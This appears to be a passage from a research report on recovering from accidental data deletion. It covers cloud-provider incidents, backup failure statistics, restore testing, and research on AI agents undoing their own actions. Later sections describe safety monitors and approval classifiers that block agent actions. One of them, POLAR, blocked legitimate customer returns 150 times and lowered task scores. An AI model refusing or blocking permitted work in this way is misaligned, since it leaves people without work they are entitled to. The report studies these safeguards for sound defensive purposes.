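Suppose the online shop rents its software from a provider that keeps the orders of 1,000 shops in one table, with a column for each shop's ID. At 14:05 a script deletes every row belonging to shop 318. If the provider restores the whole database to 14:04, shop 318 gets its orders back, but the other 999 shops lose every order they have taken since. To avoid that, the provider's staff have to do more work:

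1. They restore the old database to a separate server.
2. They find the rows belonging to shop 318 in every table and copy them out.
3. They add those rows to the live database without disturbing anything the other shops have written since.
4. They repeat this for every other system that holds part of the shop's data, such as uploaded pictures, user accounts and permissions, and bring all of them to the same moment.

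Restoring a whole database mostly means copying data, which a computer can do unattended. Restoring only part of one also requires staff to know where all the shop's data is and how the pieces refer to each other.

Repair is even harder if the shop gets a new ID. If the provider recreates shop 318 and the software numbers it 2207, every restored order, picture and permission that refers to shop 318 needs changing, as do the records of outside companies whose apps connect to the shop.

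Atlassian first tried to restore the sites by creating a new site for each deleted one, restoring the users, databases, attachments and outside apps, and changing the old IDs to the new ones. The procedure had about 70 steps, most of which had to wait for an earlier one, and staff often found unforeseen dependencies between steps. Even after they improved the procedure, a batch of sites took about 48 hours. Atlassian calculated that it would need three weeks to restore all the sites this way.

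### How automation shortened the work

On 9 April, Atlassian's engineers proposed re-creating the deleted records under their original IDs. Reusing the IDs removed more than half of the steps in the earlier restoration process, and staff no longer had to coordinate with every app vendor for each site.

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Site IDs | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | Over 30, mostly in parallel |
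| Time needed | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
| Dates of use | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | 47% |

The engineers also wrote tools to first start the slowest steps, such as restoring databases. They automated many of the remaining steps, including checking that each restored site worked.

Atlassian restored about 11 sites a day with the first method and about 190 a day with the second, but this comparison overstates the improvement because the sites restored by the first method had nearly eight times as many users on average. Measured by users, the pace roughly doubled, from about 5% of those affected per day to about 12%. The real gain may be smaller, since the first average includes three days before any customer was back.

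Because Atlassian changed methods in the middle of the outage, its staff had to rewrite many of their scripts, test the new procedure and manage both methods at once. The company still finished about a week earlier than its three-week estimate.

More than 450 support engineers worked in shifts to check restored sites, and each customer then made a final check. Atlassian (2022) told customers on 14 April that it had halved the time spent on validation.

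Automation would also have made the restoration more accurate. For most customers, Atlassian restored the main databases to a point five minutes before the deletion, so that the parts of each site matched. For 57 customers restored early, staff retrieved some database snapshots by hand and chose older ones. An audit after the restoration found the mistake, and Atlassian recovered the missing data. Without the audit, those customers might have had to find the gaps themselves, possibly after the 30-day retention window had closed.

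Atlassian met its recovery point objective of one hour but missed its recovery time objective. Afterward, it blocked bulk deletions of sites and decided to require soft deletion for customer data. In *PIR update November 2022* (2022), Atlassian announced that it was adding a delay before site deletions and had reduced the number of services that could perform them. If the sites had been soft-deleted in April, their records and IDs would still have been in place, and staff could have skipped most of the restoration work.

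### Why Azure DevOps took ten hours

On 24 May 2023, engineers at Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and planning software projects, lost 17 production databases in Brazil and had the service working again the same day. The databases belonged to one unit of the service and were deleted completely, so Microsoft could restore them whole instead of inserting old rows among new ones. This probably explains much of the difference in repair time from Atlassian.

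Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*, which quotes Microsoft's review, explains that engineers sometimes copy a production database to investigate a problem, and a daily job deletes the old copies. An update that replaced outdated code throughout the service mistakenly swapped the command that deletes one database for a command that deletes the server hosting it. Microsoft first ran the update internally without trouble. In Brazil, the job found a copy old enough to delete and removed the server along with the live databases on it.

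Microsoft's engineers knew of the outage within 20 minutes, but three things slowed the repair:

- Customers can't restore a deleted Azure SQL server themselves, as Techzine reports, and the DevOps team was in the same position as any other customer. It had to wait for engineers from Azure.
- Some of the databases were older than the backup option that the newer ones used. Copying these to a second region added several hours.
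- The web servers kept restarting a warm-up task that took about 90 minutes. Whenever one or two were ready, all the customers' requests went to them and overloaded them.

Staff solved the last problem by blocking all traffic until every web server was ready, then gradually letting customers back in. Faster backups would not have shortened that part of the outage, because the servers were failing for a different reason.

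In an earlier incident in January 2019, Microsoft's internal code deleted a number of customers' databases during another outage, according to The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019). Microsoft restored them from a five-minute-old snapshot, so customers lost any orders or other changes recorded in those five minutes.

### How Kyoto's backup program deleted research files

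Kyoto University was the only one of the four organisations to report a large permanent loss, and its own backup program deleted the files. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), maintained the program, which copied files from one large storage area of the university's supercomputer, LARGE0, to another, LARGE1.

The backup script included a command to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE improved the script and renamed the variable that told this command where to look. It then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer* quotes HPE's letter of apology, which says that the system reloaded the changed script in the middle of a run, "resulting in undefined variables". The running script had probably already passed the line that would have given the renamed variable a value. The command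 therefore deleted old files in LARGE0, where researchers kept their work, instead of old logs. (The Stack describes LARGE0 as backup storage, but the university's notices show that it was the original.)

The deletion continued for 43 hours, from the afternoon of 14 December to midday on 16 December. According to Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021), it affected files that nobody had updated since 3 December. Researchers using only recent files might therefore not have noticed.

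Ten of the 14 affected groups at Kyoto University could get files back from backup, but the other four could not. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that about 25 million files had no backup. That is almost three-quarters of the deleted files but only a little over a third of the deleted data by size. The university counted about 8 terabytes of it as actual research data.

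The four groups may have had backups switched off, since the university lets each group change its backup settings, or the backup program may already have removed their copies. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* explains that the program periodically synchronised the original and backup areas, each time deleting the copy of any file that had disappeared from the original. Staff therefore had good reason to stop the program as soon as they discovered the problem, before its next run deleted any remaining copies of the lost files.

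Stopping the backups created another risk, because they did not resume until 31 January. Any group that lost files in January would have had no copy of its latest work unless it had made its own. When the backups resumed, the university removed the faulty part of the program and changed the synchronisation to keep deleted files for about a week. That would have been long enough in December, when staff found the deletion within two days. The university still advises researchers to copy important files to another system.

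### UniSuper's copies outside Google

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with about 615,000 members and, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a size of $124 billion. It ran many of its systems in a private cloud at Google, a set of machines reserved for one customer. When Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool, they left one setting blank. TechSpot reports that this gave the private cloud a fixed term, after which Google's systems would delete it automatically. Nobody had to run a command on the day of the deletion, so nobody had a chance to notice the mistake and stop it.

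UniSuper had prepared for the loss of one location. Its chief executive, Peter Chun, said in Investment Magazine's *An implausible planning scenario* (2024) that the fund had two private clouds in different places and that the automatic deletion "wiped both clouds". iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that Google instead counts a single private cloud that ran across two zones, and says UniSuper had others. In both accounts, one deletion removed the working system and its duplicate. The second location protected the fund against a fire or a power failure, but not against a deletion at the subscription level.

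UniSuper also had backups with another provider. In a joint statement with Google, quoted in FST Media's *UniSuper systems back online after ‘unprecedented’ outage*, the fund said that these "minimised data loss" and made restoration much easier, but it did not say that no data was lost. The Pragmatic Engineer writes that without the outside backup, the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google. That may be too strong if, as Google says, the deletion affected only one of the fund's private clouds.

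Recovery was slow even with the outside copy. Future Campus' *UniSuper blames Google* (2024) reports that UniSuper told its members about the disruption on the evening of 2 May. The fund restored the last services on 15 May. FST Media suggests that it had no complete outside system ready to take over. It had the data but still had to rebuild the machines and software that used it, somewhat like a company using the backup-and-restore method after losing a region.

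UniSuper reopened in stages. Chun planned for members to log in again from 9 May and see their balances as of 29 April, according to iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024). The fund had kept trading and investing normally during the outage and would update the balances once its systems were back. Showing an old balance is fairly safe if members know its date. Relying on old data would be riskier for a business such as PocketOS, whose customers were entering new bookings into a three-month-old copy.

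Google has itself relied on copies kept apart from a live system. In 2011, it restored Gmail accounts from tape.

Recovery depends heavily on whether the provider deletes the data or only blocks access to it. When Google suspended Railway's account in May 2026, Railway's disks still existed, so the company did not have to rebuild its data from copies held outside Google.

### What these cases suggest about agents

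In all four cases, the software that deleted the data had permission to do so. An agent with the same permissions could cause the same loss, and most of the repair would be the same. A company that lets an agent administer a database shared by many customers should therefore plan for a partial restoration like Atlassian's. Giving the agent credentials for one customer at a time would limit the damage and the number of sites to rebuild.

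The Atlassian and Azure cases also weaken the argument that reviewing and testing an agent's work is enough. Both companies tested code that later deleted live data, and the tests passed because the test systems lacked data that existed in production. Atlassian's staging system had no matching site IDs, and Microsoft's internal system apparently had no copies old enough to delete.

Finding out what is missing may take longer after an agent's mistake than after a scripted deletion. Atlassian knew from the start which sites it had lost, because the script worked through a list. An agent may choose each command based on the previous result, so staff have to work out the damage from its session log and the system's own records. If the log is incomplete or the agent deleted these records too, they may have to compare the whole system with a backup.

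The repair times in the table are probably much longer than typical, because quick recoveries often go unreported, as they do when agents cause the damage. The worst outcomes may also be missing, because a small company that lost all its data might close without publishing an account.

A company may disclose the details of even a well-known outage only under pressure. Google published its own explanation, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), more than three weeks after UniSuper's outage began. iTnews reports that by then other customers had been asking whether they were at risk, and a widely shared LinkedIn post had apparently leaked some of the findings. Early figures can also be too high or too low. Kyoto University first feared it had lost nearly 100 terabytes and later reported 77, while Atlassian first estimated about 400 affected customers and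 later counted 775.

Comparing these cases with agent incidents adds another bias, because different people wrote the accounts at different times. Atlassian, Microsoft and Google published their reviews after restoring service, and had an interest in showing that the recovery worked. Reports of agent damage often come from the person who lost the data, within a day or two of the loss, as Crane's account of PocketOS did. An Atlassian customer writing on the first day of that outage could have reported that their site was gone and that they couldn't submit a complaint about it through the support form.

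## How often do backups restore when they are needed?

Atlassian and Microsoft recovered nearly all of their customers' data from backups, while Kyoto University permanently lost about 25 million files. A few well-known cases are not enough to establish which result is usual, and there appear to be no published figures on how often backups restore data after an accidental deletion. The closest evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. After such attacks, roughly two-thirds of businesses that had backups managed to restore data from them.

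Other published figures range from over 98% success to 58% failure, mostly because they measure different things. Four rates are easy to confuse:

- the share of backup jobs that finish;
- the share of restore tests that succeed;
- the share of real recoveries in which backups return at least some of the data;
- the share of real recoveries in which backups return everything the organisation planned for, on time.

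Suppose the online shop's nightly backup job finishes on 361 nights out of 365, a completion rate of 99%, but never copies the customers' photographs. Staff test the backup every month by restoring only the database, and all twelve tests succeed. Then the shop loses its whole server. It gets the database back a day later than planned and never recovers the photographs. A researcher would record this as a success if the question was whether the backups returned any data, but as a failure if it was whether the shop recovered everything on time.

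### Backup jobs that finish

The largest field studies used records from NetBackup, a commercial backup product. Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar (2015), in *Identifying Trends in Enterprise Data Protection Systems*, analysed over a million weekly reports collected from 40,000 installations over three years. They found that wrong settings were the main reason the systems performed poorly, and that many installations kept the default settings. The installations also grew in bursts, which left some computers unprotected for a time. A completion rate can exclude these computers, because there is no backup job to count until someone adds the computer to the schedule.

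A year later, *Getting Back Up* (Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar, 2016) examined 775 million jobs from more than 20,000 installations, again over three years. Wrong settings caused most job errors. Error rates stayed stable over time and across software versions, so upgrading did not noticeably improve reliability. Job size and the complexity of the backup policy helped predict later errors. Bhadkamkar worked for the companies behind NetBackup, but the researchers used machine records, which are better evidence than managers' recollections. However, the records describe backup jobs, and a job can finish without producing a restorable copy.

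AWS describes similar causes in its own backup service, where most failed jobs result from something small, such as a missing permission, an encryption key policy that blocks the service, or a quota the customer has reached. An agent that tidies up permissions could stop future backups without changing any existing copy.

The completion rate also depends on what counts as success. A sample NetBackup report from Veritas, a former owner of the product, lists 9,255 jobs. Of these, 167 failed and 1,839 finished but skipped some files. The success rate is 98.2% if the jobs with skipped files count as successes and 78.3% if they don't. NetBackup's success-rate report counts them as successes by default, according to Cohesity's documentation.

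Cohesity's *Partially Successful Job Count report* describes partially successful jobs as ones that skip files open during the backup. A running database keeps its files open, so a plain file backup of the shop's server might leave out the customer table and still count as a success. The analyst firm ESG, in a paper promoting a Veritas monitoring product, also warns that backup software can report partial or failed backups as successful.

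### The claim that 58% of backups fail

Veeam's *2021 Data Protection Report* is the source of a widely repeated headline figure, a 58% failure rate for backup and recovery. Veeam, which sells backup software, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 3,000 IT decision-makers in 28 countries, all at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Veeam reported that 37% of backups had errors or did not finish in the time allotted, and that 34% of restorations missed the expected service level agreement, a promised standard such as recovery within four hours. In a footnote, Veeam multiplied the remaining 63% of backups by the remaining 66% of restorations to get a 42% success rate, which leaves the 58% failure rate.

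The calculation counts late backups and restorations as failures. If the shop's backup is due by 06:00 but finishes at 06:10, the shop can still restore from it. A restoration that takes five hours instead of four also recovers the data.

The multiplication is also doubtful. It is correct only if the 66% describes restorations from backups that had finished properly. If respondents were describing all their restorations, the 34% already includes failures caused by bad backups, and Veeam counted them twice.

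One failed backup doesn't make data unrecoverable, because the organisation can use the copy from the night before. If 37% of nightly backups failed independently of each other, all seven in a week would fail only about once in 1,050 weeks. But real failures often repeat, as GitLab's did in 2017, so the share of failed jobs doesn't measure how often an organisation has nothing to restore.

The claim changed as Veeam and others repeated it. Veeam's report says that 58% of data "cannot be recovered". Its press release, *CXO Research* (2021), says in one place that 58% of backups fail and in another that 58% of recoveries fail. The Carnegie Endowment's *Data Retrievability and Back-Up Arrangements* applies the figure only to "noncloud backups". Computer Weekly reported that 37% of all jobs fail, without mentioning late jobs. Otava (2021), a hosting company, attributed the 37% to a survey by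 Computer Weekly.

TechTarget's *Backup failure* makes a similar claim, that "by some estimates" more than half of all backups fail wholly or partly. It doesn't name the estimates, so readers can't trace the figure to its source. It also lists faulty storage media first among the causes, whereas Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar's records point to wrong settings.

The most useful figure in Veeam's survey is that 66% of restorations met the SLA, because it measures whether recovery happened on time. However, managers estimated this figure in December 2020, and it may combine small restorations, such as one lost file, with the recovery of whole systems.

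### What ransomware victims get back

The security company Sophos publishes a yearly survey of ransomware victims. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) covers 2,158 IT and cybersecurity leaders in 17 countries. Vanson Bourne interviewed them in early 2026, and all worked at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that ransomware had hit in the previous year (Sophos, *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities*, 2026).

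The table shows how ransomware victims recovered encrypted data. The overall figures come from SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026), and the national ones from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026).

| Victims | Used backups, 2025 survey | Used backups, 2026 survey | Paid, 2025 survey | Paid, 2026 survey |
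|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 54% | 66% | 49% | 48% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 78% | 54% | 18% |
| United States | 43% | 60% | 53% | 56% |

The 66% is not a success rate for backups, because some of the other victims may have had no backups, and some may have had good ones but paid because they expected the key to work faster. The two overall figures for 2026 add up to 114%, so if they have the same denominator, at least 14% of victims used both methods. The British figure doubled in a year, probably more because each national sample included few victims than because British backups changed.

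Sophos also reports that 97% of British victims got encrypted data back by some means, in line with the global average. That figure includes victims who bought the decryption key, and may include some who recovered only part of their data. The survey can't include companies that closed after an attack.

At-Bay (2023), an insurer that also sells security services, measured restoration more directly. It found that 92% of businesses reported having backups, but that 31% failed to restore data from them during a ransomware attack. Security Magazine covered the same research under the headline *63% of organizations restore data after a ransomware attack* (2023). The two results agree if the 31% refers only to businesses with backups, since 69% of 92% is about 63%. It therefore helps to specify, when quoting either figure, whether it includes businesses that had no backup.

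At-Bay found that businesses with cloud backups were 1.5 times as likely to restore their data as those with offsite backups, which did worst. Businesses with cloud backups may also have had newer systems or more staff, so the finding doesn't show that a business would do better by replacing an offsite copy with a cloud one.

In the 2025 Sophos survey of 3,400 people, 53% of organisations fully recovered from ransomware attacks within a week, according to SC Media's *Ransomware report*, and 18% took more than a month, according to ThisDay's *50% of Global Companies Opt to Pay Ransom to Retrieve Data* (2025). The remaining 29% took between a week and a month. For comparison, Google suggests 24 hours as a starting point for deciding when its own office applications have been unavailable for too long. The survey figures probably overstate how fast backups work, because attackers encrypted data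 in only half of the attacks and some victims used a purchased key.

Independent evidence is scarce. In *Achieving Resilience*, Wunder, Wash and colleagues (2025) studied data loss and recovery in three countries, but on devices for personal use rather than company systems.

### Why an agent's deletion is different

Ransomware attackers look for backups because a victim who can restore has less reason to pay. Cohesity's *About disaster recovery* warns that attackers try to destroy backup systems. A coding agent usually has no such aim. It may delete backups by accident, but many of its mistakes don't affect them. For an organisation with working backups, the ransomware figures therefore probably understate the chance of recovering from an agent's mistake.

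An accident usually needs a smaller repair than an attack, too. After an attack, staff can't trust the servers, so they have to rebuild them and make sure the intruder is gone. After the shop's accident, the server still works and only one table is empty. Many ransomware victims also have to deal with stolen data. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that attacks that only encrypted data made up just 15% of ransomware claims at Coalition, another insurer, and cost $138,000 on average. Attacks that only stole data made up another 15% and cost $205,000 on average.

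Other differences make an agent's deletion harder to repair. Ransomware attackers announce themselves because they want money, while an agent's deletion may go unnoticed until the last good backup has expired. Ransomware victims can sometimes pay for a key to decrypt their data, but no key can restore data deleted by a TRUNCATE command. The Sophos survey also leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 employees, a group that probably includes PocketOS and certainly includes the developer of the Supabase site. Small teams may well have worse backups than the organisations surveyed.

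The figures are most relevant to agents with powerful credentials, because Sophos traces 79% of ransomware attacks to compromised identities, such as stolen logins.

Accidental deletion is worth measuring separately, because it seems to cause data loss nearly as often as attacks do. In OpenText's *Overconfident and underprotected* (2025), 51% of the organisations surveyed had lost data in a cyberattack and 45% through accidental deletion, although 97% were confident in their protection. Unitrends' *The State of Backup and Recovery Report 2025* (2025) also lists accidental deletion among the top causes of data loss. Both companies sell backup products and benefit if customers feel unsafe, but neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate deletions relative to attacks.

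### Several copies and one shared cause

Organisations keep several backup copies because any one may fail. Suppose a shop keeps five copies, each with a 10% chance of being unusable when staff need it. If the copies fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that one accident in 50 destroys every copy at once, as the deletion at PocketOS nearly did. That is a 2% chance of a shared cause. In the other 98% of accidents, the copies still fail independently, so the chance of losing everything is:

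0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0200098, or about 2%.

The shared cause makes a total loss about 2,000 times as likely. In general, for n copies that each fail with probability p, and a shared cause with probability c, the chance that nothing survives is c + (1 − c) × pⁿ. With p at 10%, the results are:

| Copies | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 2% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
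| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 2.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 2.00% |

With a 2% chance of a shared cause, going from two copies to five reduces the risk from 2.98% to 2.00%. The shop would get the same benefit by keeping two copies and halving the chance of a shared cause, for example by moving one copy to an account that the agent can't reach. More copies in the same account would add to the storage bill but barely reduce the risk.

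These percentages are invented, and the right value for c depends on the accident. For copies on one disk, c is much higher when an agent deletes the disk than when it empties a table. The shop should therefore list the accidents it worries about and check which copies would survive each one.

Copies stored separately can also share a fault. Two exports made with the same faulty program will both be useless, even if they are with different providers. GitLab recovered because its disk snapshots didn't depend on the program that had broken its daily dumps. Using two different methods protects against this kind of fault, provided both work.

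### What a restore test checks

A restore test shows whether staff can turn a backup into a working system. Tests vary in how much of the recovery they include:

| What the shop does | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that the backup job finished | A job that crashed or never ran | Skipped files, or a copy nobody can decrypt |
| Restores the database to a spare server and counts the rows | A missing key, an unreadable file or an empty table | Wrong values, such as blank postcodes, and missing photographs |
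| Runs the whole shop on the restored data and places a test order | Missing files, passwords or settings | Dependence on accounts or servers that the accident would destroy |
| Rebuilds everything on new servers without using the production accounts, and times the work | Most of the faults above, and a recovery that takes too long | Accidents that nobody thought to rehearse |

Shelley Ma, who leads incident response at Coalition, recommends the most demanding kind of restore test. She told Help Net Security that regular full exercises should show that a company can rebuild its identity systems, critical applications and files "on clean infrastructure". Identity systems control who can log in, so staff may be unable to open anything else until they restore those systems.

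Restore tests need to be timed because even a perfect backup can take too long to restore. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, reported experts' view that the main reason victims with reliable backups still pay ransoms is that nobody had tested how long restoration would take. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft described companies discovering that they have a couple of petabytes to download and that this will take three months. Downloading two petabytes in 90 days already requires a fast connection, at about 257 megabytes per second. A test on a small sample would reveal the problem only if staff also calculated the time for the full amount.

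Frequent tests also limit how long backups can be broken without anyone knowing. Suppose a fault silently breaks the shop's backups once every three years, at a random time, and staff repair it as soon as a test reveals it. With a yearly test, the fault lasts six months on average, so an accident has a one in six chance of happening while the backups are broken. Testing every three months reduces that chance to one in 24, and testing daily reduces it to about one in 2,200.

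A few successful tests are weak evidence that the next recovery will work. Four successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 49%, by the statistical method the Texas A&M researchers used for their agent tests. A year of successful daily tests lowers that limit to about 1%, though only for the kinds of failure the test includes.

There appears to be no independent figure for how often organisations test restores. GitLab runs daily tests and quarterly drills, while Wosar says many companies had never tried to restore their network before an attack. Unitrends reports a "concerning gap" between the recovery businesses expect and the recovery they get. An automated daily database test takes little staff time, as Grigorev's nightly job at DataTalks.Club shows, but a full exercise takes staff away from other work. The shop could reasonably run the database test every night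 and the full exercise a few times a year, with an extra full exercise whenever an agent or a developer changes the backup settings, the permissions or the encryption keys.

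## Can agent software reliably undo its own actions?

Backups usually help only after a person notices the damage and starts restoring the system. Researchers are building software that lets an agent undo its own mistakes while it is still working. In tests, this software has restored files and helped agents finish more tasks. It can't take back an email or a payment. There appear to be no published results from production use.

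Agent software uses three main methods: restoring a saved state, running a new action to offset each mistaken one, and checking before an action runs whether anyone could reverse it. An example shows what each method can repair. An online shop asks an agent to cut the price of a mug from $12 to $10, but the agent uses $1 by mistake. It edits the product page's text file, changes the price in the database and emails the offer to 400 subscribers.

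### Restoring saved files and processes

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that saves an agent's files and its context together. The context is everything the language model reads, such as instructions, earlier messages and the results of commands. A rewind works in four steps:

1. Before each call to the model, AgentRewind saves the context and records the working folder in a separate git repository.
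2. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it asks for a list of checkpoints and chooses one.
3. The agent writes a note about what went wrong and what to try next.
4. AgentRewind stops the agent, returns the files and context to the checkpoint, and restarts the agent with the note added.

If the shop's agent goes back to the start of its task, the product page shows $12 again. The price in the database also returns to $12 if the database is a file in the working folder, as an SQLite database can be. If the shop uses a PostgreSQL server elsewhere, the database price stays at $1. The subscribers still have the email, because AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

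AgentRewind also misses some changes inside the folder. It does not restore files that contain passwords or other secrets. If the working folder is the top level of a git repository, a rewind restores the project's files but not its git history, so any commits the agent rewrote stay rewritten. Only two of the 82 test tasks had this layout, but developers commonly run coding agents in such folders.

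Running programs are another problem because they keep data in memory. If a tool replaces a database's files while the server is running, the server may fail or overwrite them with old data from memory. According to Zhuang and colleagues, DeltaBox, another 2026 system, restores both files and the state of running programs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent. If the shop's database server ran in that sandbox, DeltaBox could return the price to $12 both on disk and in memory. But a production database normally runs outside the sandbox, where DeltaBox couldn't restore it.

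### Does rewinding help agents finish their work?

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements and reports the first one that fails. The run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row.

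| What happens after a failed check | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent continues, and a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent starts again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent can use AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

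With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's advantage over starting again was not statistically significant. Its gain was also smaller on the unmodified Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, where it completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing without rewinding. MettleBench probably suits rewinding better because its requirements depend on each other, so an early mistake can spoil later work.

One task shows why restoring a file can be better than repairing it. The agent had to fix a library for reading astronomical images and leave six deliberately faulty image files unchanged. A wrong setting made a program overwrite all six with valid images. An agent that continued from there created new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals, and the agent never passed the check. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the point before the overwrite, kept its finished repairs and reran the program with the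 right setting.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the agent's context was rewound but its files were not, it completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for an agent that never rewound. The files still contained changes that were no longer in the agent's context. Without the note, the rate was 51.2%, probably because agents repeated their mistakes.

The note can also cause mistakes. If the shop's agent writes "the new price is in the database" and the rewind then restores the database, the note becomes false. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* by separating lessons that remain true after a rewind from claims about the current state. Their system also has a model review the agent's progress at intervals, so a rewind doesn't depend on the agent asking for one. The system raised average success rates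 by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

Many runs fail even when the agent can rewind. Zhuang and colleagues gave the agent another chance from the same point in 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure. The agent completed the task in 30% of them with AgentRewind and in 8% without it.

### Running compensating actions in reverse order

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a different method for databases, which they called a saga. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

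| Step | What the agent did | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed $12 to $1 on the product page | Put $12 back in that line |
| 2 | Changed the database price to $1 | Set the price to $12 |
| 3 | Emailed 400 subscribers | Email them a correction |

The software would send the correction first, then fix the database, then the page. Reverse order is the safe default because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a database may block the deletion of a customer who still has orders, so the software must delete the orders first. The shop would do better to fix the mug's price first, though, because people can keep buying it for $1 while the correction goes out.

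A compensating action can fail too, for instance if the email service is down, so the software has to record which actions it has finished and retry the rest. Each action should also be safe to repeat. To correct a price from $1 to $12, for example, the software should use "set the price to $12" rather than "add $11 to the price", which would make the price $23 if it ran twice.

Even if every action succeeds, the shop does not return to its original state. Subscribers have received two emails, and some may have ordered mugs for $1. The saga has no step for handling those orders because nobody planned for them, so someone has to decide whether to honour them.

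*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent systems that apply this idea to language models. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails, but these actions may not fit what actually happens. STRATUS, which repairs cloud systems, records each action as it happens and can reverse only what it has recorded. It groups actions into limited batches and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep a batch or have an "undo agent" reverse it.

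### Classifying an action before it runs

If software can tell in advance that an action is irreversible, it can stop the agent and ask a person. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes for this purpose, each with a suggested rule:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Reading the price of the mug |
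| R1, restorable | The agent can put the recorded earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing an unpublished page after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Removing an employee's access |
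| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without approval | Emailing the subscribers |

The class depends on both the action and the preparation for it. In the researchers' registry of tools, a general command for changing a database is R4. The shop can lower the class to R1 if its software saves the old price first and can write it back, provided no customer sees the wrong price in between. Saving the price doesn't lower the class of the email. Tools missing from the registry default to R4.

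The registry covers 536 tools, and its labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI help. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the labels. An AI system suggested most of his ratings and he approved them in batches, so the review was not independent. Even so, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. He agreed with only one of the 31 "restorable" labels. These labels matter most because they let an agent change something without asking. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who could see a change or carry out the recovery.

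Asking for approval also interrupts people. The researchers applied a version of their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. Saving a copy before certain file changes, so that the agent could proceed without asking, eliminated only one request. Developers who have already switched off approval prompts because they were too disruptive may not accept this many.

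POLAR replaces the classes with a score. For each change that an agent proposes, it searches a set of handwritten rules for actions that would reverse it. An exact reversal scores close to 1. A reversal with some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores:

confidence in the rule × (1 − size of the loss)

With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81. An irreversible action scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If the shop's page edit scores 1, the price change 0.99 and the email 0, the sequence scores 0 and POLAR would block it. This would happen even if the agent had used the correct price, because the score measures only whether someone could reverse the actions.

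This causes trouble when a job includes irreversible actions. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, with the largest gains for weaker models at the airline. At the shop, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times, although customers can legitimately ask for returns. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method, which the researchers built for comparison, improved the score in 7 combinations.

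The airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. A separate test restricted POLAR to accepting only exact reversals. The airline's rules contained none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak model may do better when it changes less. The tests also never ran the reversals that POLAR found, so they don't show whether those would have worked.

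### When an undo removes other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi did run undo commands, and found that several damaged work done after the agent's action. Besides the whole-file restoration and three-way merge described earlier, they tested a cautious method that restores a file only if nobody has edited it since. They used four small text files in each case:

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Three-way merge |
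|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left alone | Only the agent's edit removed |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

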